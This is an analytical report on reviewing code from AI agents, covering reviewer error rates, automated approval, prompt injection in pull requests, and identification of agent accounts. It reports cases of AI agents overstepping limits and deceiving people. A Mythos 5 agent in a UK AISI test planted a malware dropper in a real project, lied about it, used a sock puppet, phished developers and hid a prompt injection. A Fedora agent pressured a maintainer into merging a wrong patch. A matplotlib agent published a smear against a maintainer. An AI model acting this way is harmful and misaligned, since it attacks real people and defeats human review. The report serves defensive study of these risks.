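| 0 (independent) | 4% | 16 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 | 10.4% |
| 1 (always err together) | 20% | 0 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer catches only half as many extra defects as an independent one would. The last column also depends on the assumption that the reviewers behave identically on a share r of defects and independently on the rest. Under that assumption, adding more reviewers could not bring the miss rate below 10% at a correlation of 0.5.

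Nobody has measured a correlation that applies to all code, and the available experiments disagree. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. They recognised 70 (78.7%), so a model can find many of its own mistakes when asked. But all 89 were vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

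*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers, giving each 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones of the same requests. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the strict ones, which included GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The models told the wrong version from the correct one in only 4–19% of pairs. A team that required two such reviewers to agree would either let most of the bad changes through or block around half or more of the good ones.

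These results may differ because they involve different kinds of mistakes. A common security flaw is visible in the code, but a false assumption about what the program should do may not be, and a reviewer with the same information as the author has little to check that assumption against. If this explanation is right, giving the reviewer more information about the users' needs may help more than using a different model.

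Using a different model to review the code may still help. In Vercel's template for building similar systems, the reviewing agent uses a model from a different company than the agent that writes the code. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models that found their errors often overlap. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models, so two excellent reviewers may be less independent than a team expects.

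A second pass can also damage good code if the reviewer makes the corrections itself. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that reviewing its own drafts helped Codex but not Claude, perhaps because Claude had already checked more while writing. The reviewer sometimes broke a correct program by tidying up code that handled an unusual input.

A person may be a valuable second reviewer even if they miss more defects than a model. If an AI reviewer misses 20% of defects and a person independently misses 40%, both miss 8%. Two AI reviewers that each miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would both miss 12%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do, which suggests that the two complement each other.

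Reading the AI's comments first may reduce this benefit. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. A reviewer could protect their independence by reading the change before the AI's comments, at least for risky changes, though this gives up some of the convenience of AI review.

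### Approving low-risk changes without a person

Bhati's proposal to match scrutiny to risk also addresses the independence problem, because a risky change would need several kinds of evidence, not just a second model's approval. Practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues expect matching scrutiny to risk to shorten waits, and expect longer waits if a person must approve every change.

Meta has tried this on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a company system called RADAR, in which a change must pass several stages:

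1. RADAR checks who or what wrote the change. It excludes certain kinds, such as people's changes to open-source code or to code covered by financial-reporting law.
2. A machine-learning model estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a running service. By default, only the safest 5% of people's changes qualify. The limit is the safest 20% for most automated sources and the safest 50% for approved AI tasks with a good record.
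3. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk disqualifies the change.
4. If the change also passes automated validation, RADAR can merge it.

Changes that fail go to a person. Some AI-written changes have a looser limit than people's changes because an AI task that makes the same kind of change thousands of times builds up a record. To qualify for the looser limit, a task must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days.

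RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes at Meta and merged more than 331,000 of them. Meta reverted the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These results show that the company can find a large set of changes that rarely cause trouble. They don't show that the language model reviews as well as a person, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to fail anyway. It would be fairer to compare them with equally low-risk changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, though they may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

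Any such system will misjudge some changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, which leaves the other 40% among the changes it rated safer. A volunteer project would have an even harder time because it has no comparable history of incidents to train a model on.

A project could still use simpler rules. GitHub lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve, so a project could allow it to approve documentation but not the code that handles logins. A file's location is a crude measure of risk, but a reassuring description from a stranger doesn't affect it. Reviewers usually judge risk by the author's reputation, which may be getting less reliable. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he now has to read everyone's changes as if an intern had written them, because he doesn't know how much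 attention the author gave them.

### Instructions hidden in a change

An AI reviewer has to read text that the author of the change controls, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions for an AI system in text it will read. For example, an attacker could write a code comment telling the reviewer to ignore a vulnerability or approve the change. Planted instructions have already turned up in a real project. Monperrus concedes that researchers have no complete defence against this, and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness. Running several AI reviewers may not solve the problem, because the same planted text could mislead them all.

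Copilot reads a project's instruction files from the branch under review, not from the project's existing code. GitHub's documentation presents this as a convenient way to try out new instructions, but it means that a pull request can change the rules Copilot uses to review it. A project that lets Copilot approve changes should therefore at least prevent it from approving changes to those files.

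Vercel treats every issue, comment and pull request as potentially hostile. Its agents work in isolated environments with only the passwords and keys they need, which limits what a successful prompt injection can steal or damage. Isolation doesn't stop a misled agent from recommending a harmful change, so Vercel relies on the person who merges changes to catch it.

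## How reviewers notice a harmful pull request

Relying on maintainers to block bad changes worked in one well-documented case in 2026 and failed in another. In July, a maintainer refused a malicious pull request from an AI agent after a student warned that it contained malware. In May, a maintainer of the installer for Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, merged an agent's incorrect patch because the agent kept answering every objection.

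### What readers of the July pull request could see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

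One of the agents ran on Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. The agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through the software of a developer unconnected with the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays reporting by Reuters, the developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in records inside the test network.

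Between 25 and 28 July, the agent opened a pull request against myNetwork, one of this developer's open-source projects. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes it as an apparently ordinary bug fix that also contained a dropper, a small program that installs other malware. Anyone who opened the page could see an unfamiliar username, a description of a useful fix, and a diff that included code unrelated to that fix, but not that an AI had written it or that the same agent was emailing developers to trick them into running malicious files.

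Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the change and warned the maintainer that it contained a dropper. According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the malicious code, but in the Reuters account Demir's warning came first. These accounts don't show whether the maintainer would have noticed it alone. AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agent left behind, so outsiders can no longer check the original discussion.

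### Why the student doubted himself

The agent responded to the warning by changing the code. It claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing and kept urging the maintainer to merge. iTnews reports that the agent had actually replaced the malicious code with a new variant. A second account then presented itself as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change independently and thought it would be helpful.

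Demir told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the replies from both accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. His doubt was sensible, because he thought two people had read the same code and disagreed with him. But the second account was a sock puppet run by the same operator as the first, so its review added no evidence.

The replies also moved the argument from the code to the author's intentions. The excuse that test code was left in by accident is believable, because programmers do make that mistake, and a stranger can't disprove it.

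### What running the code settled

Demir ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can't damage the rest of the machine, and used Claude to help evaluate it. This confirmed that the code was malicious. He also found that the agent had opened an issue containing a hidden prompt injection on another of the developer's projects, myPhotos. The injection was aimed at the developer's AI coding tool.

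That discovery is a reason not to rely on an AI model's reading alone. A program's behaviour in a sandbox is harder to dispute. The isolation is essential because the attacker may want people to run a suspicious change on an ordinary computer, and this agent was sending people files to get them to do so.

A suspicious result from a sandbox is much stronger evidence than an uneventful one. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a change is malicious. Suppose also that a test run shows suspicious behaviour for 70% of malicious changes and 1% of harmless ones. If the reader sees suspicious behaviour, the chance of malice rises from 50% to almost 99%:

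0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.986

If nothing happens when the code is run in a test, the chance that it is malicious falls only to about 23%, because some malicious programs do nothing until they reach the right machine or receive a command. Few maintainers would merge a stranger's change at those odds, so an uneventful test run is a poor reason to dismiss a specific warning.

### Closing the request

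The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons and confirmed that it contained a malicious dropper. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

A maintainer in this position can reasonably refuse a change without being certain it is malicious. If merging malicious code would do H units of harm and rejecting a good fix would do B, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of malice is above B/(B + H). If H is 50 times B, that threshold is about 2%. Waiting does even less harm than refusing, so Demir's warning was a good reason to hold off even while he was unsure of it. Anyone could use the same reasoning to block a rival's change by calling it malware, so a warning should point to particular lines that someone else can check.

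GitHub's hold on newcomers' automated checks offers only limited protection in a case like this. If myNetwork ran such checks under the default setting, the hold would have applied, because the account had no merged change in the project. The dropper then couldn't have run on the machines that perform the checks until a maintainer released them, so Demir would have had time to read the diff first. But the hold involves no inspection of the code, and a maintainer can release the checks without reading the diff. Unless the project requires the checks to pass, a maintainer can also merge the change while they are waiting.

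The agent had also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer. SC Media reports that some carried malicious downloads meant to steal GitHub credentials. With those credentials, the agent could have bypassed review and merged the change itself. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier.

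### What a warning would have changed

AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. Its agents took unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs, under unusual conditions. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task as intended, though agents in other runs misbehaved with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

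In October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why the model had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious change. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on to continue, to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the agent continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

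After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These results make it doubtful that the maintainer could have stopped the agent by explaining that real people would get hurt, although a note in an agent's own summary is different from a stranger's protest in a comment thread. Asking the agent about its intentions would not have been a reliable test either, because the model's answers to direct questions often didn't match what it did, and in the real discussion it denied wrongdoing.

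The reasons it gave itself were also often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained an instruction file for Claude, but a human developer who uses Claude would have the same file.

Anthropic's separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, when the company replayed the incident from one particular point, the model started the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%. The 83% rate applies only once the model has reached that point, so it doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would attack a real project in most tests.

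Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested this way frequently attacked, even though they said when asked that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also worry about automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, because a monitor may accept the same bad excuse as the model. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged this behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Such monitoring doesn't help a volunteer maintainer, who sees only the code and the comments.

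### The incorrect patch in Fedora's installer

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson wrote to Fedora's development and testing mailing lists about an account that seemed to be running an AI agent without supervision. He thought it was great that someone was trying to fix things but found the results erratic, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a report from the Linux news site LWN. As far as anyone has reported, the Fedora case involved no hidden malware.

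Williamson was still going through the account's history in Fedora's bug tracker, but he had already found several problems. The agent had assigned dozens of bugs to the account, though the account's owner didn't maintain the affected software and couldn't have released a fix. It had closed some bugs as soon as it proposed a fix to the project that makes the software, before Fedora's users could get the fix. It had also dismissed reports as not being bugs. Some of its comments only repeated what the reporter had written, and others sounded plausible but were wrong.

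According to the Linux news site It's FOSS, the most serious problem was a pull request to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. The patch was described as a fix for a boot failure, but it made the installer preserve an option passed to the Linux kernel. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged the patch.

The Anaconda team later reverted it, but two related pull requests had already shipped in Anaconda 45.5 on 26 May, the day before Williamson's message. The changes stayed in the released installer until version 45.6 came out on 2 June.

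### Why persistence worked in one case

In both cases, the agents answered every objection and kept asking for a merge. The myNetwork maintainer had help from someone who could produce evidence, a single test run that showed what the code did regardless of how the agent explained it.

The Anaconda maintainer had to decide something less clear-cut, whether a patch fixed a boot failure. To find out, someone has to reproduce the failure, apply the patch and try again, perhaps on a particular kind of computer. Without that test, the discussion was about whose explanation sounded better, and the agent could always produce another. The maintainer could have asked for proof that the original problem was gone, preferably from the person who reported it, because an agent can write a convincing test log without access to the affected computer.

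The timing of the second reading also mattered. Demir read the myNetwork change before anyone merged it, whereas Williamson noticed the pattern in Fedora only after one release had gone out. Neither seems to have found the problem as the assigned reviewer. Williamson also had an advantage over someone reviewing one pull request, because he was looking at everything the account had done. He could see dozens of wrongly assigned bugs, which don't look like an honest mistake the way a single bad patch does.

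The argument took much more effort from the maintainer than from anyone on the agent's side, where it took almost no human effort. If a maintainer needs ten minutes to read a reply, check its claims and write an answer, ten replies take 100 minutes, more than twice as long as a 45-minute review. Merging or closing the request ends the conversation with one click, but a conscientious maintainer may hesitate to close it, feeling that each new argument deserves an answer.

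Even a small chance of giving in adds up. If a maintainer has a chance q of giving in after each reply from the agent, the chance that they have given in after n replies is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5%, that is about 10% after two replies, 23% after five and 64% after twenty. The real chance surely changes during the discussion, since some people get tired and others get annoyed. The agent doesn't get tired, so a longer discussion favours it unless the maintainer's annoyance outweighs their tiredness.

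Setting a limit in advance would help. For example, a maintainer could answer two rounds of objections and then close the pull request, offering to reopen it if the author brings new evidence. This is slightly more generous than ezyang's advice to give unknown contributors one chance. The limit will sometimes be unfair to someone who is right but explains things badly. Asking for evidence rather than a better argument reduces that unfairness, because someone who has found a real bug can usually show it.

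Williamson asked the operator to stop the agent from assigning bugs and changing their status, and to have a knowledgeable person review the agent's confident claims before it posted them. Those are good rules, but they only work if the operator follows them.

### How often reviewers find planted vulnerabilities

People know about these two cases because somebody noticed them, so the cases can't show how many harmful changes reviewers have merged without noticing. Experiments can give some idea of that number, because the researchers know where the flaws are.

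For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 freelance developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and on average they found about a third. More experienced developers were not reliably better. The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more that did not exist, so some of their apparent skill came from being more willing to report problems.

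If each reviewer independently had a one-in-three chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one reviewer found it would be 56% with two reviewers and 87% with five. Real teams probably gain less from adding reviewers, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

Warning reviewers that code contains a flaw helps some of them find it, but others still miss it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied a common mistake in which a program trusts whatever a user types. They asked 146 people, most of them with several years of professional experience, to review code that contained it. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after the researchers told them it existed, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still couldn't. Participants did better when the code showed how an attack would work.

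Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested a milder hint in a follow-up experiment with 150 participants, reported in *Less is More*. They found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. The figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise eightfold only if it starts at 12.5% or lower. An eightfold rise in the odds would turn a 20% chance into about 67%. Giving reviewers a security checklist as well made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code.

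These results suggest that many reviewers miss vulnerabilities because they aren't looking for them. This is a problem for the reviewers in the survey by Newman and colleagues, most of whom said AI had shifted their attention toward design and intent. A reviewer deciding whether a feature is a good idea may miss a line that installs malware. Demir's comment was valuable even before he had proved anything, because once he mentioned a dropper, anyone reading the change was reviewing it for security.

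The experiments could underestimate or overestimate how often reviewers notice harmful changes in real projects. The participants didn't know the code, whereas a maintainer might immediately see that a line doesn't belong. But the participants also knew that researchers were studying them, and they had no other pull requests waiting. The flaws were mostly of the kind that programmers create by accident, and nobody used a second account to argue with the reviewers.

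### Why people miss what they rarely see

Every participant in these experiments had something harmful to find. A maintainer may go years without receiving a malicious pull request, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* that people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. They had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The images were no harder when tools were rare, but people had learned that the answer was nearly always "no", so they gave up searching sooner.

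Psychologists have argued about how far this applies. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared, which suggested that many misses were hasty button presses. Other researchers used harder searches and found that the effect remained even when people could correct their answers. Experts show the effect too. When Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of breast X-rays into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when half of the X-rays they were reading showed cancer.

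A code reviewer has to work out what the code does rather than spot a shape, so an experiment with email is a slightly closer comparison. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave each participant 300 simulated work emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed in the group where attacks were rarest. Code reviewers are unlikely to be entirely free of this effect, but its size in these studies can't simply be applied to pull requests.

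A large number of harmless agent changes may make a harmful one harder to find, because reviewers have less time for each change and learn that looking closely turns up nothing.

An organisation could plant flawed changes in the queue so that reviewers find something more often, as airports do with fake images of weapons. This would take a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose a company has 10,000 changes, ten of them harmful. Raising the harmful share to 5% would require about 516 planted changes, which would take 387 hours to review at 45 minutes each. Raising it to 1% would require 91 planted changes and 68 hours. The company would also have to ensure that nobody could merge a planted change by accident.

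A short practice session is an easier approach. Wolfe and colleagues later found that brief periods of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. A team could review ten old changes with known flaws every few months. Whether the benefit would last in code review is unknown.

### How false alarms swamp rare attacks

Nobody can read every change with full suspicion, so a team might use an automated screen to choose which ones need a security review. But when attacks are rare, most of the alarms are false, even if the screen is good.

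Suppose that 10 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and that a screen flags 90% of the harmful changes and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags nine harmful changes, misses one, and flags about 100 harmless ones. Reviewers then have about 109 changes to check, of which only about one in twelve is harmful. At 30 minutes each, this takes them about 54 hours.

| Harmful changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Total flagged | Share that is harmful | Time to check them |
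|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | about 509 | 1.8% | 254 hours |
| 90% | 1% | about 109 | 8.3% | 54 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | about 19 | 47% | 9.5 hours |
| 60% | 0.1% | about 16 | 38% | 8 hours |

The workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% saves 45 hours, while reducing the detection rate from 90% to 60% saves only 1.5 hours and lets three more attacks through. A company choosing a screening tool should therefore ask how often it flags harmless changes, since sellers have less reason to advertise that rate than the detection rate.

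Checking the flagged changes would take 54 hours, while a full review of all 10,000 changes at 45 minutes each would take 7,500. Whether reviewers can spare 54 hours depends on how fast the changes arrive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened about 44 pull requests a month, so 225 such developers would produce 10,000 in a month. Checking the flagged ones would take up about a third of one person's job. A volunteer project that receives 20 changes a week would need almost ten years to reach 10,000, so it would have to check about one flag a month.

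A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Before any screening, the odds that a change is harmful are 10 to 9,990, or about 1 to 1,000. Harmful changes are flagged 90 times as often as harmless ones (90% against 1%), so the odds for a flagged change are about 1 to 11. In the test run described earlier, malicious changes behave suspiciously 70 times as often as harmless ones (70% against 1%). If a flagged change also behaves suspiciously in the sandbox, the odds that it is harmful rise to more than 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

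Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. If a harmless program that updates itself sets off both, the second test adds less evidence. A team that reviewed only the changes flagged by both tests would have about seven to check but would miss almost four of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers should therefore use the test run to choose which flagged changes to look at first, and should keep a change flagged even if its test run finds nothing suspicious.

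Screening may also reduce the rare-target effect, because one in twelve flagged changes is harmful, compared with one in a thousand in the whole queue. But this depends on how rare attacks are, and the one-in-a-thousand figure was invented. If only one change in 100,000 is harmful, the same screen gives more than 1,100 false alarms for every attack it catches. A reviewer would spend over 550 hours on harmless changes for each harmful one, and would probably stop expecting to find anything long before then.

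The 90% detection rate also describes a single attempt. An agent whose change is flagged can alter it and try again, as the one at myNetwork did after Demir's warning. AISI reports that this agent also considered continuing under a new identity. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the screen, an agent would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That chance would be lower if the screen caught the same trick every time, but it might be higher if the feedback identified the line that was flagged.

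## Judging an unfamiliar account

Maintainers who can't read every change closely often look at who sent it. In the slop study, they cited the author's profile in 82 closures. Raskin and colleagues also quote a message from the transformers project that lists a new GitHub account and an unusually high number of forks within 24 hours as two common reasons for flagging a pull request. Someone who forks dozens of projects in a day may well be sending changes in bulk, but neither a new account nor a high number of forks shows who wrote the code or whether anyone will take responsibility for it.

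Reviewers tend to merge four questions about an account:

- Continuity: does the same holder control the account as before?
- Personhood: is a person writing the code and comments?
- Accountability: will an identifiable person or organisation answer for the change?
- Independence: does someone run this account separately from the others in the discussion?

Whether an account is run by a person, who is accountable for it, and whether it is independent of other accounts are separate questions. Maintainers know which company runs Copilot's coding agent, even though the agent isn't a person. A person who steals an account hasn't earned the trust that the project gave its owner. Two colleagues who praise each other's changes are both accountable but not independent. An account's owner can also be known but not paying attention, as seems to have happened in Fedora.

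| Signal | What it helps to answer | Cost of faking it | Whom it can wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Continuity, weakly | Waiting, or taking over an old account | Newcomers |
| Contribution history | Continuity | Little for typo fixes, a lot for years of real work | People whose earlier work is private |
| Posting pattern | Personhood | Adding pauses to a schedule | People who work at night or in bursts |
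| Signed commits | Continuity | Nothing with a new key, a lot with someone else's | Most contributors, who never sign |
| Bot label | Personhood, and sometimes accountability | Nothing, since an agent can use an ordinary account | Useful bots that declare themselves |
| AI-disclosure line | Whether AI helped | Seconds to add or delete | Honest users of AI |
| Endorsement | Accountability, if maintainers know the endorser | One extra account | Newcomers without contacts |

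### Age and contribution history

A maintainer may learn very little from an account's age. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes three pull requests from an account that had been almost inactive from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. Claude had corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were right, but Neil closed all three requests without comment because he concluded that the sender wanted to improve their profile rather than the project.

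A rule requiring a minimum account age would have let this contributor in. The sudden return after more than seven years is a weak hint that someone else is using the account, but people stop programming and come back, and nothing in Neil's story suggests the account was stolen.

Contribution history is more informative because it can show skill, but contributions that take little effort also count. Neil points out that someone can ask Claude to pick projects, find small faults in them and submit the fixes. Each accepted fix then makes the profile more convincing to the next maintainer.

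Other methods take even less effort. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes "reputation farming", in which people comment on or approve pull requests that are already closed so that their profiles look busy. Others falsely claim to belong to a well-known organisation or display another user's statistics. The researchers' detection system scored above 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if most flags are correct and the system finds most of the real cases. But they tested it on only 392 examples, of which 82 were user accounts, and they balanced abusive cases with normal ones. Most real accounts are presumably honest, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong in practice.

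An account can also take credit for someone else's work. Git, the program that records changes, lets developers enter any name and email address as a commit's author, and GitHub links the commit to the account that has registered that address. In *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) demonstrated three ways to exploit this system. An attacker can submit a commit under a trusted contributor's name, or add a famous developer's name to the history of a malicious project. The attacker can also register an unclaimed address from old commits, and GitHub will then credit the attacker with those commits.

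GitHub didn't require users to prove that they controlled such a secondary address. Across 50,328 widely used projects, the researchers found 573,043 addresses that an attacker could claim. GitHub considers this way of crediting commits a deliberate choice, and its support staff handle disputes.

After a newcomer has used up their one chance, ezyang wants a "more costly signal" that they are worth engaging with, though he doesn't specify one. Such a signal is useful if it is much harder for an impostor to produce than for an honest contributor. For example, testing a printer fix on the actual printer is a useful signal because the honest contributor already has the printer. Account age is not useful in this way because an impostor can wait as easily as an honest contributor can.

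### What a signed commit proves

A developer signs a commit with a private key, a secret file that only she should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the commit was signed with that private key and hasn't been altered since. If a contributor's last hundred commits were signed with the same key, another signature made with it is good evidence that the new commit comes from the same contributor, although a thief who copied the key could also have signed it.

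A signature doesn't show that the signer is a person, because an agent can hold a key too. It also doesn't make a stranger accountable, since anyone can create a key for free. A "Signed-off-by" line is ordinary text, not a cryptographic signature, and Claude added one on behalf of Neil's contributor.

Requiring signatures would exclude most people until they started signing their commits. Holtgrave and colleagues found that, not counting the signatures GitHub adds to edits made on its website, 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and only 2.0% had signed all of theirs. In 72.1% of projects, nobody had ever signed a commit.

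Signing commits is most useful for established contributors who always do it, because an unsigned commit under their name then stands out. But someone who takes over the contributor's GitHub account could add a new key to it, so maintainers should check whether the key has changed as well as whether the signature is valid.

### How researchers flag automated accounts

At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots produced about 38% of the review entries. The researchers had to remove these before they could measure how much people were reviewing, and they did so in four steps:

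1. They compared usernames with a list of well-known bots, and looked for names that end in "-bot" or resemble testing and release tools.
2. They searched email addresses for words such as "noreply", "automation" and "service".
3. They examined the behaviour of busy accounts that these searches had missed. For authors, the clues were branch names that follow a template, activity in only one repository and missing authorship labels. For reviewers, they were comments that follow a template, little variety, and many entries with no text.
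4. They decided borderline cases by hand, such as people who start a review bot by mentioning it in a comment.

Each of these clues has an innocent explanation. GitHub offers a "noreply" address to people who want to keep their email private, a new employee may work in just one repository, and a person who approves changes without commenting leaves the same empty entries as a bot. Combining the clues and checking doubtful cases by hand reduces mistakes, but He and colleagues don't report an error rate.

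Researchers who trusted existing labels would have made larger mistakes. When Duma and colleagues inspected the pull requests labeled as human-written in the AIDev dataset, they found that bots and coding agents had written some of them, and they removed 1,044 pull requests.

Searching for bot accounts misses many agents that work under a developer's name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* combined several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code up to autumn 2025. A search for its bot account alone found only 28,154, or 3.3%. A missing bot label is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the code.

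Branch names reliably identify some agents but not others. Bodkin and colleagues confirmed an agent's involvement in 98% of branches beginning with `copilot/` and 95% of those beginning with `codex/`, but only 49% for `cursor/` and 42% for `claude/`. The unconfirmed branches aren't necessarily human work. A person may have chosen the name or continued an agent's work on their own computer.

Labels and usage logs can conflict even inside a company. He and colleagues' logs showed no AI use by 113 developers, but 36 of them had written at least one pull request that carried the company's AI label. The logs covered only Cursor and Claude Code, so these developers may have used another tool.

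### Identifying agents by how they write

Another approach is to ignore the labels and look for an agent's habits. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) told five agents apart with an F1 of 0.97. That task is easier than a maintainer's, because every pull request in the test came from one of the five.

His later study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), adds human authors and unknown agents. He trained a model on 33,580 pull requests from the same agents and 6,618 from people, all from AIDev. He first removed co-author lines, links to the tools and the tools' names, so that the model would have to rely on style. Descriptions and commit messages provided nearly all the useful information, and the code almost none. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan", while Codex writes very short commit messages.

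| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Name the agent, out of five known ones | F1 of 0.96 |
| Same task, giving every agent equal weight | F1 of 0.84 |
| Agent or person, using all the data | F1 of 0.89 |
| Agent or person, from the title and description only | F1 of 0.85 |
| Same task, in repositories that were not in the training data | F1 of 0.81 |
| Notice that a pull request comes from an unknown agent | AUC of 0.84 |

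An AUC of 0.84 means that, given one pull request from an unknown agent and one from a known agent, the model picks out the unknown one 84% of the time. Ghaleb considers this good enough for "triage rather than adjudication", so a maintainer could use the model to choose which pull requests to look at but not to decide who wrote them.

The same caution applies to telling agents from people. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 81% of agents' pull requests and 81% of people's. If agents wrote 20 of a project's 100 pull requests, the detector would flag about 16 of those and 15 from people, so nearly half the flags would be wrong. If agents wrote 80 of the 100, it would flag about 65 from agents and only 4 from people. A project that closed every flagged pull request would wrongly close many more from people in the first case, even though the detector is equally accurate in both.

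Some of the model's apparent errors are errors in the labels. Of the pull requests labeled human in AIDev, 5.0% disclosed the use of AI, and the model rated 10.5% as more likely than not to be an agent's. Among those it rated most likely to be an agent's, the disclosure rate was 39.1%, so the model was clearly detecting some AI use. But people can write tidy descriptions with headings and checklists, and someone who used AI only to improve their English might be mistaken for an agent.

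Evading detection is easy in some cases. Removing the disclosure markers lowered the model's F1 for identifying Claude Code from 0.72 to 0.45, but made almost no difference for Codex and Copilot. Ghaleb acknowledges that a user could also tell an agent to write in a plain, human style. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents may behave differently.

### The matplotlib agent and its missing operator

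Sometimes the maintainer knows that an agent sent the change but not who is responsible for it. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library, in response to an issue marked as suitable for newcomers. Willison (2026) noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account's profile displayed a string of crustacean emoji, which users of the OpenClaw agent software favour.

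Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer Matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request. The project requires a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh, it had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting changes to other projects.

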